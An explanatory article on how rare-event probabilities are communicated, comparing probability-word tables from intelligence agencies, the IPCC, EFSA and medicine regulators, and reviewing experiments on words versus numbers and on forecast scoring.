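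People in the 2013 study asked for forecasts in several formats, with simpler messages, more local detail and advice on what to do. They also wanted better explanations of earthquakes that are less likely but more destructive. GNS Science developed its scenarios in response, and the 2016 participants wanted these to include likely damage and advice on preparing. A family can't work out from the probability of a magnitude 6 earthquake whether its chimney will fall. Research on users elsewhere is scarce. Wein and colleagues note that, before the Canterbury work, the only real evaluation of how agencies communicated aftershock forecasts followed the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California.

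### What a reader gets from each scale

| | Red List, criterion E | Palermo | Torino | USGS table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader recover the probability? | Only a minimum, given the generation length | Yes, given the energy and date | No, only a broad range | Yes, except where the table gives a count |
| Does it separate very small risks? | No, not below 10% in 100 years | Yes, at any size | No, most are level 0 | Yes, if the table has enough decimal places |
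| What changes as time passes? | Nothing until someone reassesses the species | The value rises if the probability stays the same | Nothing, unless the probability or damage estimate changes | Each update starts new windows |

The Palermo scale is the only one of the four designed for very small risks. For the same asteroid and date, chances of one in a million and one in a billion differ by three points on this scale, while both would be zero on the Torino scale. Non-specialists would struggle with the Palermo scale, though, because a negative value can still mean a serious danger. It also needs a reliable background rate for events of every size. Astronomers can estimate this rate partly from craters on the Moon, but there is no comparable record for coups or nuclear wars.

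The scales differ most in how a nearer date affects the rating. Suppose the chance of impact by 2024 YR4 had stayed at 3.1 percent until a month before the possible collision. Its Torino level would still have been 3, but its Palermo value would have risen from −0.2 to +1.8. The Palermo scale compares the chance of impact with the chance of a random impact of similar size in the time remaining, which is very small for a single month. The higher value would have been useful to officials with only a month to evacuate people.

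Each new Red List assessment or aftershock table starts a new time window, so there is no fixed end date. A species listed under criterion E in 2016 with a ten-year window may still be critically endangered in 2026, but the ten years must then be counted from a new assessment. In Canterbury, the year that began in October 2015 and the year that began in February 2016 overlapped by more than seven months. A resident who compared 50 percent with 63 percent without looking at the dates could easily have thought that scientists were revising their forecast of one earthquake, but the second figure excluded the earthquake that had just happened.

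## Do translation tables for probability words work?

In experiments, translation tables, which tie each probability word to a range of percentages, have helped readers very little unless the percentages were right beside the word. Most tables also have too few words for rare events. Intelligence agencies and scientific panels still print a word more often than a number and publish the table separately. Sherman Kent's bands were an early example of such a table. The US Geological Survey prints the probability of an aftershock in its forecasts, so readers don't have to guess it from a word.

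### Five official tables

American intelligence analysts must take their probability words from a list in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, whose current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The IPCC's scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and the IPCC seems not to have replaced it, though it is now preparing its Seventh Assessment Report. Teigen reproduces NATO's 2016 table and one from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks.

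| US intelligence | UK intelligence | NATO | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | Highly unlikely, under 10% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost impossible, 0–1% |
| | | | Extremely unlikely, 0–5% (optional) | Extremely unlikely, 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | | Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% | Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 10–33% |
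| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40 to just under 50% | Even chance, 40–60% | About as likely as not, 33–66% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% | Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 66–90% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | | Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 90–95% |
| | | | Extremely likely, 95–100% (optional) | Extremely likely, 95–99% |
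| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95 to just under 100% | Highly likely, over 90% | Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 99–100% |

The five bodies all give different ranges for "unlikely" and "likely". All five ranges for "unlikely" overlap only between 25 and 33 percent, and those for "likely" only between 66 and 75 percent. At 58 percent, an intelligence analyst in Washington or London would write "likely", while a climate scientist would write "about as likely as not".

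The tables conflict more on the stronger terms. "Highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent in a British assessment but less than 10 percent in a NATO one. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent to the British and more than 90 percent to NATO. A British officer who copies either phrase from a national report into a NATO report therefore changes the probability it conveys. "Almost certain" starts at 95 percent for British and American intelligence analysts and at 99 percent for the European Food Safety Authority.

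The British yardstick has gaps between its ranges, so a 7 percent chance has no term. This does little harm if analysts round to the nearest 5 percent, because every multiple of five from 5 to 95 falls inside a range except 50, which is too high for "realistic possibility" and too low for "likely". Kent wanted to ban adjectives in front of "possible", so he would presumably have objected to "realistic possibility".

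The American ranges meet at their edges, so an analyst can call a 20 percent chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". ODNI requires analysts to use these terms or a matching set that starts with "remote". Both sets cover only 1 to 99 percent, so neither has a word for a chance of 1 in 200.

The ranges at the low end of the IPCC's scale are nested, so a 0.5 percent chance can correctly be called "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "exceptionally unlikely". This suits authors who can show that a probability is below 33 percent but can't say how far below. But readers who see "unlikely" would naturally assume that the probability is at least 10 percent, because otherwise the scientist would have written "very unlikely". The IPCC's 2001 ranges, which the New Zealand volcano survey used, did not overlap.

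The overlaps also make the scale awkward to test. *Words or Numbers? (2025)* gave one group of people IPCC terms and another group exact percentages, which required a single number for each term. It paired "unlikely" with 25 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" with 1 percent, partly because earlier studies had found that people read the words that way. But 1 percent also counts as "unlikely" on the official scale. If the two groups decide differently, the reason may be the choice of 25 percent rather than the use of words or numbers.

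None of the five tables includes a time window. ICD 203 tells analysts to address an event's timing as well as its likelihood, but it has no standard terms for timing.

### One word for 1 in 200 and 1 in a million

The lowest class on the IPCC and EFSA scales runs from 0 to 1 percent. It includes both a chance of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in a million, which is 5,000 times smaller. A government might build a barrier against a flood with the higher probability and ignore one with the lower.

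All five tables would have worked poorly for the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose chance of hitting the Earth rose about 60-fold, from 0.05 to 3.1 percent. An impact would have stayed a "remote chance" on the British yardstick and "highly unlikely" on NATO's table. The American table would have had no term for it until the probability passed 1 percent, and then "almost no chance". EFSA's wording would have changed once, from "almost impossible" to "extremely unlikely", but few readers would have guessed from either phrase that astronomers were preparing a warning.

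Mastrandrea and colleagues also reserve the likelihood terms for findings in which IPCC authors have "high" or "very high" confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A rare event with few past cases will often fall short of this, and authors are then supposed to describe the evidence without giving a probability. When the evidence supports a precise range, such as 90 to 95 percent, the guidance recommends giving the range and leaving out the term. The terms are therefore meant for evidence that supports high confidence but not a precise range. Mastrandrea and colleagues do encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with severe effects, in numbers where possible.

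### "Rare" side effects

The European Commission's table for the side effects of medicines separates small probabilities much better. Each term stands for a range ten times higher than the one before. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies in English and compared these ranges with the numbers that patients and other members of the public gave for the terms, pooling the averages where possible.

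| Term | European Commission | Readers' pooled average | Lowest and highest study averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | Over 10% | 60% | 39% and 72% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 34% and 71% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 13% and 23% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 7% and 21% |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | Not pooled | Not pooled |

If a million people take a drug with a "rare" side effect, the Commission's definition implies that between 100 and 1,000 of them will suffer it, but the average reader would expect 100,000. Readers also saw almost no difference between "common" and "very common". In two studies that scored answers as right or wrong, with 1,053 participants in total, about 70 percent of answers were outside the official range. Mistakes were more frequent for the terms for rarer side effects.

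A table like this can cause harm. For example, a patient who thinks a "rare" but serious reaction affects one person in ten may reasonably refuse a useful drug.

The figure of 10 percent depends partly on how researchers asked the question. One study in the review offered 262 women who had been treated for breast cancer a fixed set of answers, from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58 percent chose 1 in 10,000, the bottom of the Commission's range. Andreadis and colleagues left the study out of their averages because the women could not choose anything above 1 in 100. About half also chose 1 in 10,000 for "very rare", and 40 percent did for "very uncommon", so many may have just picked the lowest answer available. People apparently know that "rare" belongs near the bottom of a scale and take the number from whatever scale they are given. A patient reading a leaflet without a scale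 may not have any particular number in mind.

Severity made little difference to readers' estimates. They put the chance of a "rare" severe side effect at 10 percent and of a "rare" mild one at 14 percent, but each figure comes from only three studies and has a wide margin of error. Earlier experiments had found that people gave the same word a higher probability when the consequences were worse. Readers here may have assumed that severe side effects are less common.

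### Tests with the table one click away

According to Teigen, organisations seldom check whether readers understand their tables as intended, and researchers who have checked have often found large gaps between the intended meanings and readers' interpretations. David Budescu and colleagues ran the best-known tests of the IPCC scale. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises two of these tests and reports a new, larger experiment.

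In both of Budescu's studies, people read sentences from IPCC reports and put numbers on the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". In one study, their best estimates fell inside the official range 21 percent of the time without a translation table and 19 percent when they could consult one, so access to the table did not help. Printing the range in the sentence raised the figure to 30 percent. The average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were only ten points apart, at 44 and 54 percent.

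The other study, which was online, compared numbers in brackets with a link to the table. The brackets raised the average overlap between readers' ranges and the official ones from 18.5 to 33.6 percent. Participants clicked the link about one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues used the American table, whose ranges don't overlap. They recruited 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. A randomly chosen quarter saw only the words. Another quarter could open the table through a link, and a third group could hover over the word to see its range. The last group saw the range in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone then gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the writer had meant.

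| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the width that a reader's range shares with the official range, divided by the total width the two cover. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent shares 10 points with the official range of 5 to 20 percent, and together the two cover 19 points, so the overlap is 53 percent. Ranges that don't meet get a negative score. An overlap of 66 percent therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of readers understood the word.

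Brackets roughly doubled the overlap, while the link and the range shown on hovering added only 7 or 8 points. The most likely reason is that people mostly didn't look. In the link group, 47 percent opened the table at least once, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Across the whole group, people opened it for about one sentence in eight, the same rate as in Budescu's study. The hovering group looked at the range for about one sentence in four.

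These rates alone nearly account for the results. If readers score 66 when they see the range and 32 when they don't, the link group should average 36 and the hovering group 41. They actually scored 39 and 40. The calculation is crude, because a reader may remember the range when the same word comes up again, and people who look things up may be more careful anyway. Still, the only problem with a link or a pop-up seems to be that most readers ignore it.

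Outside an experiment, people probably look up the meanings even less often. These participants had signed up to hear about a research project, and their instructions pointed out the link or the hovering function. Defence Intelligence, the analysis branch of the British Ministry of Defence, gave its readers less help. It posted updates on the war in Ukraine on Twitter with phrases such as "realistic possibility" and explained the yardstick in a separate news story.

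The best result also doesn't cover the rarest events. Budescu's studies and the main part of Wintle's tested the same four terms, and the lowest American range for any of them was 5 to 20 percent. Nobody in these experiments read "almost no chance (01–05%)" or "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" in a sentence. Brackets did reduce disagreement most at "very unlikely" and "very likely", which is encouraging.

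### Readers and writers who keep their own meanings

Even when the range appeared on the screen beside the word, 18 percent of participants' best estimates fell outside it.

Budescu and colleagues suggested several causes for the low scores in their studies, including the vagueness of the words and readers' existing beliefs. People's interpretations of the IPCC sentences varied with their politics and their views on climate change. A reader who thinks climate scientists exaggerate can take "very likely (>90%)" as an exaggeration too, and report 70%. Wintle and colleagues found no link between politics and best estimates for their intelligence sentences. Those sentences were mostly about foreign countries, on which participants may have had weaker opinions. People who were better with numbers kept closer to the official ranges.

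Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". Their best estimates for it had a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice with negative words because they pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't. This is a problem for forecasts of rare events, which mostly need negative words.

An organisation can also reduce misreading of its table, at no cost, by printing both ends of each range. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues that Wintle's team cites, people gave less extreme answers than the IPCC intended, but the gap was smaller when the range had two ends ("0–33%") instead of one ("<33%").

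A word can also distort how readers interpret the number beside it. Knapp and colleagues tested the European regulator's advice to print a term and a frequency together in a randomised trial with 339 users of a cancer-information website, which Andreadis and colleagues included in their review. The combination raised the perceived risk of side effects. A reader who takes "common" to mean 59 percent may still overestimate the risk after reading "up to 1 in 10".

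Writers don't reliably follow the tables either. A former intelligence analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that analysts are "quite unlikely" to consult ICD 203, meaning less than 30 percent of the time, and called the tool restrictive and cumbersome. The same writer thought it was often enough to tell a customer that an event was "likely, and more than probable", but ICD 203 gives "likely" and "probable" the same range. The complaint that a seven-point scale rarely suits an email or a telephone call is fair, but a shorter scale would leave even less room for rare events.

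Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors also applied their terms inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that the distinctions between the panel's three scales (evidence, confidence and likelihood) remain unclear. Teigen points out that the reports also rely on "can" and "could", which aren't on any list. British analysts may use other probability words, but the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* require them to explain what the words mean.

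### Numbers in the text

According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, when there was general dissatisfaction with the intelligence reaching the White House.

A Canadian unit kept up a similar practice from 2004 to 2011. Its director, Alan Barnes, had analysts add a score out of ten to probability words. An analyst might write, for example, that a country was "very unlikely (1/10)" to start a war in the next six months. Some analysts objected that the numbers would look like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they got used to the practice, and that people paid closer attention to the judgements because of the numbers. He was assessing his own reform, but his account does show that analysts can work this way for years.

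Tenths are too coarse for rare events. A 3 percent chance would round to 0/10, which looks like "never". The American range "(01–05%)" is better, and "(about 1 in 5,000)" would be better still for a very rare event, but a writer who states the probability this way no longer needs a translation table.

### Tables built from readers' answers

Another remedy is to fit the table to its readers. Researchers ask a large group what each word means, and set the boundary between two neighbouring words at the probability where people would be equally ready to use either.

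The researchers have two ways to find the boundary between two terms. The first uses only readers' best estimates of what each term means. If 15 percent is as common a best estimate for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely", the boundary is 15 percent. The second also uses the lowest and highest values each reader gives. Suppose a reader says that "very unlikely" means at least 5 percent, at most 25 percent, and ideally 10 percent. The term then fits 10 percent perfectly, and the fit falls in a straight line to zero at 5 and 25 percent. At 20 percent, the fit is (25 − 20) / (25 − 10), or one third. The researchers average these triangles over all readers and put the boundary where the resulting curves for the two terms cross.

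Wintle and colleagues did both with answers from 809 people and got ranges fairly close to those in the American table, particularly around the middle. People interpreted the terms at the ends less extremely, taking "almost no chance" to mean more than the official 1 to 5 percent and "almost certainly" to mean less than 95 to 99 percent.

Letting readers decide what the words mean works poorly for rare events, because it widens the lowest class and makes small probabilities harder to distinguish. A reader-built scale for medicines would put "rare" at about 10 percent and have no separate word for a side effect that affects 1 person in 5,000. Wintle and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest reserving some words for very narrow ranges, such as 0 to 1 percent. Readers would then have to learn those words, which they have failed to do with the existing tables.

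The way researchers collect the answers can also exclude rare events before anyone draws a boundary. Duan and colleagues built their table of human readings by combining several older studies. One study used a seven-step scale, which they spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so the lowest step became 0 percent and the next 17 percent. They also replaced ranges with their midpoints, so "likely" became 70 percent instead of 55 to 85 percent. Single numbers make it easier to score a language model, but they don't show how much people disagree.

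The British yardstick is partly a table of this kind, since the UK government chose its terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. New Zealand's GeoNet also based its table on public usage. But individual readers can differ from the average. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, EFSA's advisers Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) found that research on the best format was limited overall, and they based some of their advice on judgement.

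### Converting between two people's words

In 2004 Tzur Karelitz and David Budescu proposed letting people keep their own probability words and translating between individuals. The forecaster and the decision maker each show beforehand what their words mean to them. When the forecaster uses a word, a conversion rule replaces it with the decision maker's closest equivalent.

The Scottish avalanche forecasters show why this might be useful. One of them took "likely" to mean avalanches on 8 slopes in 100, and another took it to mean 64. If a climber calls 8 in 100 "unlikely", the software would change the first forecaster's "likely" to "unlikely" and perhaps leave the second's as it is. Neither the forecasters nor the climber would need to learn a table.

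Conversion is practical for an analyst who briefs the same minister every week, but hardly for a public warning to a million people, because they haven't filled in the questionnaire it requires. It also can't create distinctions that a person's vocabulary lacks. If the minister's lowest phrase is "very unlikely" and covers everything below 10 percent, a chance of 1 in 200 and a chance of 1 in a million will both be converted to that phrase. Once the forecaster has supplied numbers for every word, printing the number would be simpler.

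Language models could in principle convert between probabilities and words for large audiences. *Consistent but Miscalibrated (2026)* asked models to describe an event's likelihood with one term from a fixed list, and tested whether rewording the instruction changed their choice. The models were consistent but poorly calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also concluded that consistency and accuracy are only loosely related in language models. For example, a model that always describes a 20 percent chance as "very unlikely" is consistent, but it will mislead anyone who takes the phrase to mean 5 percent.

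## Should forecasts of rare events use words, numbers or both?

A forecast of a rare event should usually give a number and a date. It still needs words to explain the reasons for the number and to advise people on what to do. The evidence for this is fairly good when the chance is 10 percent or more, but weaker for much rarer events.

Before President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. Their written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success". General David Gray, who wrote it, expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of what forecasts lose when they are worded vaguely, opens with this story.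 Kennedy might still have approved the invasion if the report had given the 30 percent figure, but he would have known what his advisers thought of its chances.

### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and a deadline, anyone can score it. The most common method is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Friedman and colleagues use the example of a 60 percent forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2017. If he had lost it, the score would have been (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. He was still president when the year ended, so the score was (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36.

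"Assad will fall soon" cannot be scored, because it gives no probability and no deadline after which the outcome would be recorded as 0. When Assad fell in December 2024, someone who had said "soon" in 2016 could have claimed success, and a critic could just as reasonably have called the forecast a failure.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 score 0.0001 and 0.000001, both almost perfect. If it does happen, they score 0.980 and 0.998, both terrible. A logarithmic score separates them better. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the two forecasts would score −4.6 and −6.9 if the event occurred. A forecast of zero would then score minus infinity, which seems harsh but is a good reason not to call rare events impossible.

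### What rounding costs

From 2011 to 2015, volunteers in the Good Judgment Project answered questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. A research agency of the US intelligence community set the questions. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 of the forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They divided the probability scale into classes, one for each probability word, and rounded each forecast to the middle of its class. With three equal classes, for example, 70 percent becomes 83 percent. They measured how much this rounding worsened the Brier scores.

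| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, average loss | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, average loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven terms in the US intelligence table | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal classes | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40% | 10% |
| Three classes ("low", "moderate" and "high" confidence) | 12% | 7% | 236% | 55% |
| Two classes ("we judge that it will" or "won't") | 31% | 22% | 562% | 142% |

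Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of performers in each year of the tournament. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were so good before rounding. If a superforecaster gives a 1 percent probability to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to about 7 percent, the middle of the lowest of seven equal classes, raises the score to 0.005, which is 50 times worse but still small.

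Rounding ordinary forecasters' probabilities to fit the words in the official American table reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, which is a weak argument for abandoning the words. But this calculation assumes that every reader takes each word to mean the middle of its official range, and experiments on translation tables show that many readers don't. Accuracy is therefore lost through misreading as well as rounding, and the loss from misreading is probably much larger.

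Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on early warning of mass killings, that the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events. This was true of the superforecasters. For their forecasts below 14 percent or above 86 percent, rounding to seven equal classes worsened scores by 86 percent on average and 32 percent at the median. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding worsened the average score by 3.4 percent but slightly improved the median, and with logarithmic scoring it improved the median by 7.5 percent. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently too confident near zero, and moving their estimates towards the middle helped.

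A very small number is therefore worth printing only if the forecaster, or the model used, has some record of getting such numbers right. The tournament results also can't show how well people distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, because nearly a fifth of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent and had to be treated as 1 and 99 percent in the logarithmic test. On average, the forecasts were for only 76 days ahead.

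An hour of training in probability, work in a team and practice all predicted who gained from precision, while numeracy, education and style of thinking hardly did. Kent's "poets" therefore have less reason to avoid numbers.

### How many forecasts are enough?

A single outcome reveals little about a forecaster, and the number of forecasts needed for a verdict grows quickly as events become rarer.

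Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of independent events the same probability, and the events happen twice as often as forecast. The last column shows roughly how many forecasts are needed for a standard statistical test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, with a 5 percent risk of finding an error when the forecaster is accurate.

| Forecast | True frequency | Forecasts needed |
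|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 15 |
| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

A seismologist who issued a 1 percent forecast every week would need about 15 years to collect 800 of them, and an analyst who makes one war forecast a year would need 800 years.

Intelligence services sometimes have enough forecasts to check how well calibrated their analysts are, if the forecasts were recorded in a form that allows scoring. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Barnes's Canadian unit, whose analysts put numbers beside their words, and found that the analysts had been too cautious. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that military and civilian officials were overconfident. He surveyed 1,894 of them, who made 63,130 judgements, mostly on quick questions rather than in real intelligence work. Statements they considered 90 percent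 likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time. The bias was similar whether officials answered in words or in numbers, so switching to words wouldn't have removed it, but two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

This suggests that an agency can partly make up for the shortage of rare events by testing its forecasters on hundreds of ordinary questions to learn whether they tend to be overconfident. It would still have to assume that someone whose 70 percent forecasts are reliable also makes reliable 1 percent forecasts, and the tournament gives some reason to doubt that.

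Another approach is to forecast smaller versions of the same disaster. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms caused by AI. The harms range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are easier to observe, so they can provide evidence about the forecasters' accuracy and perhaps about the larger risks. This works well for earthquakes because small ones are common and their frequency is related to that of large ones. It is much less clear that AI accidents follow such a pattern.

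### A decade of yearly outlooks

Most published forecasts are never scored. Every December, banks and political-risk firms publish outlooks for the coming year. Erika Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama who runs a geopolitical advisory firm, graded 135 of them, published over ten years by 15 institutions including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund. A second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16 percent named the event that went on to move markets (Mouynes, 2026, *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*). Mouynes says the format includes no odds or deadlines, so forecasters can't be proved wrong.

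The 16 percent is hard to interpret. Mouynes could identify the event that moved markets only after the year was over, and some such events are nearly impossible to foresee the December before. An outlook that gave a pandemic a 2 percent chance in 2020 would have done well, while one that listed 50 possible shocks without odds would have had a good chance of including the right event. Before calling 16 percent poor, we would need to know how often a simple list of the usual worries contains the right event.

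Her criticism of the wording is stronger. "AI is a risk", one of her examples of a typical entry, can't be wrong in any year. She also warns against admiring people for a single success. The lecturer Jiang Xueqin became famous for predicting a war between the United States and Iran, but he had made hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong or unresolved. The same caution applies to her own favourable example, a statistical model that picked all four semi-finalists of the 2026 World Cup, because that was only one tournament.

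Mouynes overstates when she says nobody had kept score. Eurasia Group reviews its annual list of top risks, and Stratfor regularly grades its forecasts, as in *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026). But a firm can easily be generous when it grades its own forecasts if they carry no probabilities, because an easy call then earns as much credit as a hard one. Eurasia Group, for example, forecast that the lack of international leadership would get a lot worse in 2025, and the review by its subsidiary, GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, describes this as "an easy call".

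### Does a number imply a method?

In autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. People in the field call such an estimate "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Hubinger's estimate gave an event, a deadline and a probability, but it still drew a lot of criticism.

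Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains part of the reaction. Most probabilities people meet, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure, so listeners assume that an expert's number does too. Valentine's analogy is a financial adviser who puts the chance of losing everything at 0.05 percent and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

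Forecasters can say where a number came from: "There is no good model for this, but if I had to choose, I would say 20 percent." Valentine recommends this, but points out that people who quote such a statement usually leave out the first half. The alternatives also have drawbacks. "A small but serious chance" omits the estimate, a survey median isn't the speaker's own view, and refusing to give a number conveys very little. Giving the number with its source seems best, preferably in the same clause, as in "my guess is 20 percent", because the source is then harder to cut.

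In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numbers make judgements look more scientific than they are. In experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants, they described risky proposals with probabilities in either words or numbers. People who saw numbers were less willing to support the proposals and more willing to gather further information, whereas false confidence should have made them quicker to approve.

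Participants who estimated probabilities in numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was largest among the weakest estimators. An organisation that switches to numbers should therefore train its forecasters first, or its forecasts may become clearer but more overconfident.

Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to tie them to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true, a problem that no training can remove. If people were still alive at the deadline, they could record that extinction hadn't happened, but that would hardly distinguish a forecast of 10 percent from one of 1 percent.

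### Uncertainty that resists numbers

Ben Recht thinks that most uncertainty can't be quantified. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026), he gives the example of a 95 percent chance that economic growth will fall between 0 and 7 percent. That 95 percent depends on a chain of modelling choices that nobody can verify, and the interval leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. He argues that people want a plan for what to do if the forecast fails.

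Recht goes further in *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026), arguing that experienced people such as firefighters rely on plausible stories rather than probabilities. "You can't assign a probability to a story you couldn't envision", he writes. This is a good argument against treating a list of probabilities as a complete account of the future, but a weaker one against putting a number on an event that somebody has already named. Anyone who warns of an earthquake or an invasion has envisioned it, and calling it "likely" already expresses a view of its probability, though less clearly than a number would.

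A precise forecast can also be useless if it answers the wrong question. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast could have been exactly right without warning them about laptops. Stories are better than numbers for finding questions that planners have missed. Once a planner has imagined the laptop, a dated probability is better for showing how seriously to take it.

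Recht also objects that a forecaster who gives a probability always has an excuse, because "we said there was a chance" fits any outcome. A forecaster who uses words such as "possible" has the same excuse. Forecasters who give numbers lose it if, for example, the events they put at 5 percent keep happening one time in four. But it takes dozens of forecasts to show such a pattern, so Recht is right about a single rare catastrophe.

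### Who benefits from vague words?

Forecasters may choose words because words are easier to defend. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested this with 500 people who knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had to describe it to someone else. When they earned more if the other person guessed accurately, only 14 percent preferred words to a number. That share rose by 25 percentage points when they earned more for pushing the guess up or down. In a second experiment, in which academics described research findings to policymakers, the rise was 29 points.

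The reason seems to be deniability. If the true chance is 57 percent, "66 percent" is a lie, but "probable" is arguably true and may persuade just as well. Ranges offer the same protection. In another version of the experiment, senders could choose between an exact number and a range ten points wide, and the incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Readers can't tell whether a forecaster who writes "10 to 40 percent" is uncertain or is hiding a more exact estimate.

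Vague words don't always protect the forecaster, however. Collins and Mandel (2019), *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when an event given a low probability happened, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. "Unlikely" sounds more like a promise that the event won't happen than "10 percent" does. When the event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words kept more credibility. Since most rare events don't happen in any given period, a forecaster who cares about reputation has a reason to say "unlikely" nearly every time, even though the word will hurt their credibility more than a number would if the event happens.

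### What audiences do with words and numbers

Research is mixed on whether the public prefers words to numbers, although organisations often defend words on those grounds. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (2019) finds no clear answer in earlier work. In practice the sender chooses the format, and Mandel and Irwin mention a study of tweets from the US National Weather Service in which 99.9 percent of the probability forecasts were in words.

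Their own experiment is the most direct comparison of words, numbers and both. They showed 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a NATO-style table of probability words, then an imaginary intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report said that half of them were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive (or to die), gave the official numerical range instead of the word, or gave both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

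| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Answered exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 23% |
| Word and range | 69% | 6% |
| Range only | 69% | 3% |

People who saw only words gave a median estimate close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just seen the table. Some people apparently don't connect such words with numbers at all. People who saw the range alone were as accurate as those who saw it with the word.

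The comparison makes numbers look a little better than they are, because someone who has just read "10% – 40%" needs only to repeat a figure from that range, which doesn't show that they can use it well. The experiment also tested only two ranges, neither of them near zero. But people don't always repeat what they have read, since almost a third gave an estimate outside the range.

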